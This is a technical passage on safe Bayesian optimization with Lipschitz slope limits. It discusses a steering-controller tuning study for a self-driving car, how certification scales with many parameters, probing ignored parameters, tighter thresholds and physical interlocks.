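*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety functions and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. It also had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways displacement of 1 metre on a straight, because a badly tuned controller could follow corners closely and still oscillate on straights.

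In simulation, Menn and colleagues ran each method 100 times with one, two and three parameters. Neither the Lipschitz method nor the version of SafeOpt for several constraints caused any violations. The simulations therefore show that the controller could still be tuned under the slope limits, but they don't show that the limits made the search safer.

On the car, 15 trials with one parameter improved the objective by 70 per cent, and 13 trials with all three improved it by a further 28 per cent. None of the 28 trials was unsafe, which would be consistent with a violation rate of up to about 10 per cent if the trials were independent. Menn and colleagues chose the slope limits from expert knowledge and simulations. For the distance from the path, the limit was 4 metres per full parameter range in the first experiment and 10 metres in the second. With the larger limit, a trial that deviated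 from the path by at most 0.5 metres certifies as safe a ball around it with a radius of 0.14 of the parameter range, if the noise is at most 0.1 metres.

A communication fault also sent some wrong measurements to the optimizer. Menn and colleagues regard this as a realistic test that the method passed. However, the certificate assumes that no measurement is wrong by more than E, and a transmission error can be larger. A falsely high reading enlarges the certified ball just as a true reading of that value would. Checking each value against the vehicle's own log before the next trial would protect the assumption better than increasing E.

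### A slope limit with many parameters

Under a slope limit, any direction could be dangerous, so the search is slow when there are many directions. For the table, we assume a slope limit of L = 10 and a precise measurement with a margin of one at the centre of a unit cube, so each trial certifies a ball of radius 0.1.

| Number of parameters | Certified change if all move equally | Share of the cube certified | Fewest steps from centre to corner |
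|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 3.1% | 8 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0005% | 13 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 23 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 50 |

Fifty steps would be manageable if the right direction were known and the margin stayed at one. When the direction is unknown, the optimizer has to choose among 100 independent directions with almost no information about the region outside its balls.

The same L may also be too low for a machine with more parameters. If each parameter alone can change g by up to 2 per unit, changing all D together can change it by up to 2√D per unit of distance, which is about 2.8 for two parameters and 20 for 100.

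Separate limits for the parameters make better use of engineering knowledge. If parameter i changes g by at most Mᵢ per unit, then

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − Σᵢ Mᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ′|

An engineer can combine this sum with a GP on a slice. The GP certifies settings of the few parameters under search, and the sum bounds the effect of changes in the rest. Suppose 96 other parameters can each drift by up to 0.01 during operation, and each changes g by at most 0.5 per unit. Together they can lower g by at most 0.48, so a setting on the slice with a certified margin of 0.5 remains safe.

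### Probing the ignored directions

An engineer can test the ignored parameters by changing each one slightly and measuring g. These probes need a certificate that covers all the parameters. For g_B, the slope limit of 3 certifies a probe at x₂ = 0.1 because the step reduces the seed's margin by at most 0.3.

At that probe, g has fallen by 0.095. With noise of 0.1, nine trials at the seed and nine at the probe put the difference two standard deviations from zero. To test 98 ignored parameters, each with an effect of this size, the engineer needs about 580 trials, even when all the comparisons share the same 90 seed measurements, which are included in that total.

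Changing all 98 parameters together takes fewer trials, but each can then move by only 0.034. If only x₂ matters, its effect at that distance is 0.025, and detecting it takes about 260 trials.

If a probe finds that a parameter has an effect, the engineer should add that parameter to the model. The probe is much less useful for predicting how far the parameter can safely move. Extrapolating linearly from the measured slope of g_B predicts a margin of 0.43 at x₂ = 0.6, where the true margin is −0.28.

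Probes are more useful for limited purposes, such as checking how the final setting responds to the drift expected in operation. If x₂ can drift by 0.05 in one direction, an engineer can measure g at that distance and use the slope limit to bound g between the setting and that point. With many drifting parameters, there are too many combinations to measure, so the engineer again needs an assumption about how their effects combine.

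### Tighter thresholds and interlocks

Raising the safety threshold by a fixed amount protects against errors up to that amount. On the slice x₂ = 0, requiring g_B to be at least 0.3 leaves enough margin for x₂ to drift by 0.1 under the slope limit of 3. However, x₁ can then rise only to 0.78 instead of 1.

Changing the safety threshold cannot fix a projected model that the optimizer uses everywhere. That model gives (0, 0) and (0, 1) the same lower bound, so any threshold that excludes the unsafe setting also excludes the seed.

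A physical interlock, which stops a trial when a sensor reading approaches a limit, does not depend on the GP, so it can catch an unsafe effect of a parameter that every model has left out. But it needs enough time to react and a safe state to switch to. If a car is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second, an interlock that triggers 1.5 metres from the path has half a second before the car reaches the 2-metre limit. An interlock can usually turn off a particle beam safely, but not a drone's motors. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that some SafeOpt-type methods switch to a backup controller instead.

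If an interlock stops a trial that the optimizer had certified, the engineer should suspend the search and look for the wrong assumption.

Interlocks can also act on parameters instead of sensors. A lock that keeps x₂ at 0 during tuning and operation makes g_A and g_B equivalent for every setting the machine can run. The projected model is then as safe as the full one, provided its norm bound is valid on the slice. This takes less work than testing the ignored directions, but it works only for parameters the engineer can control. Temperature, wear and load usually have to stay in the model or be covered by a margin.
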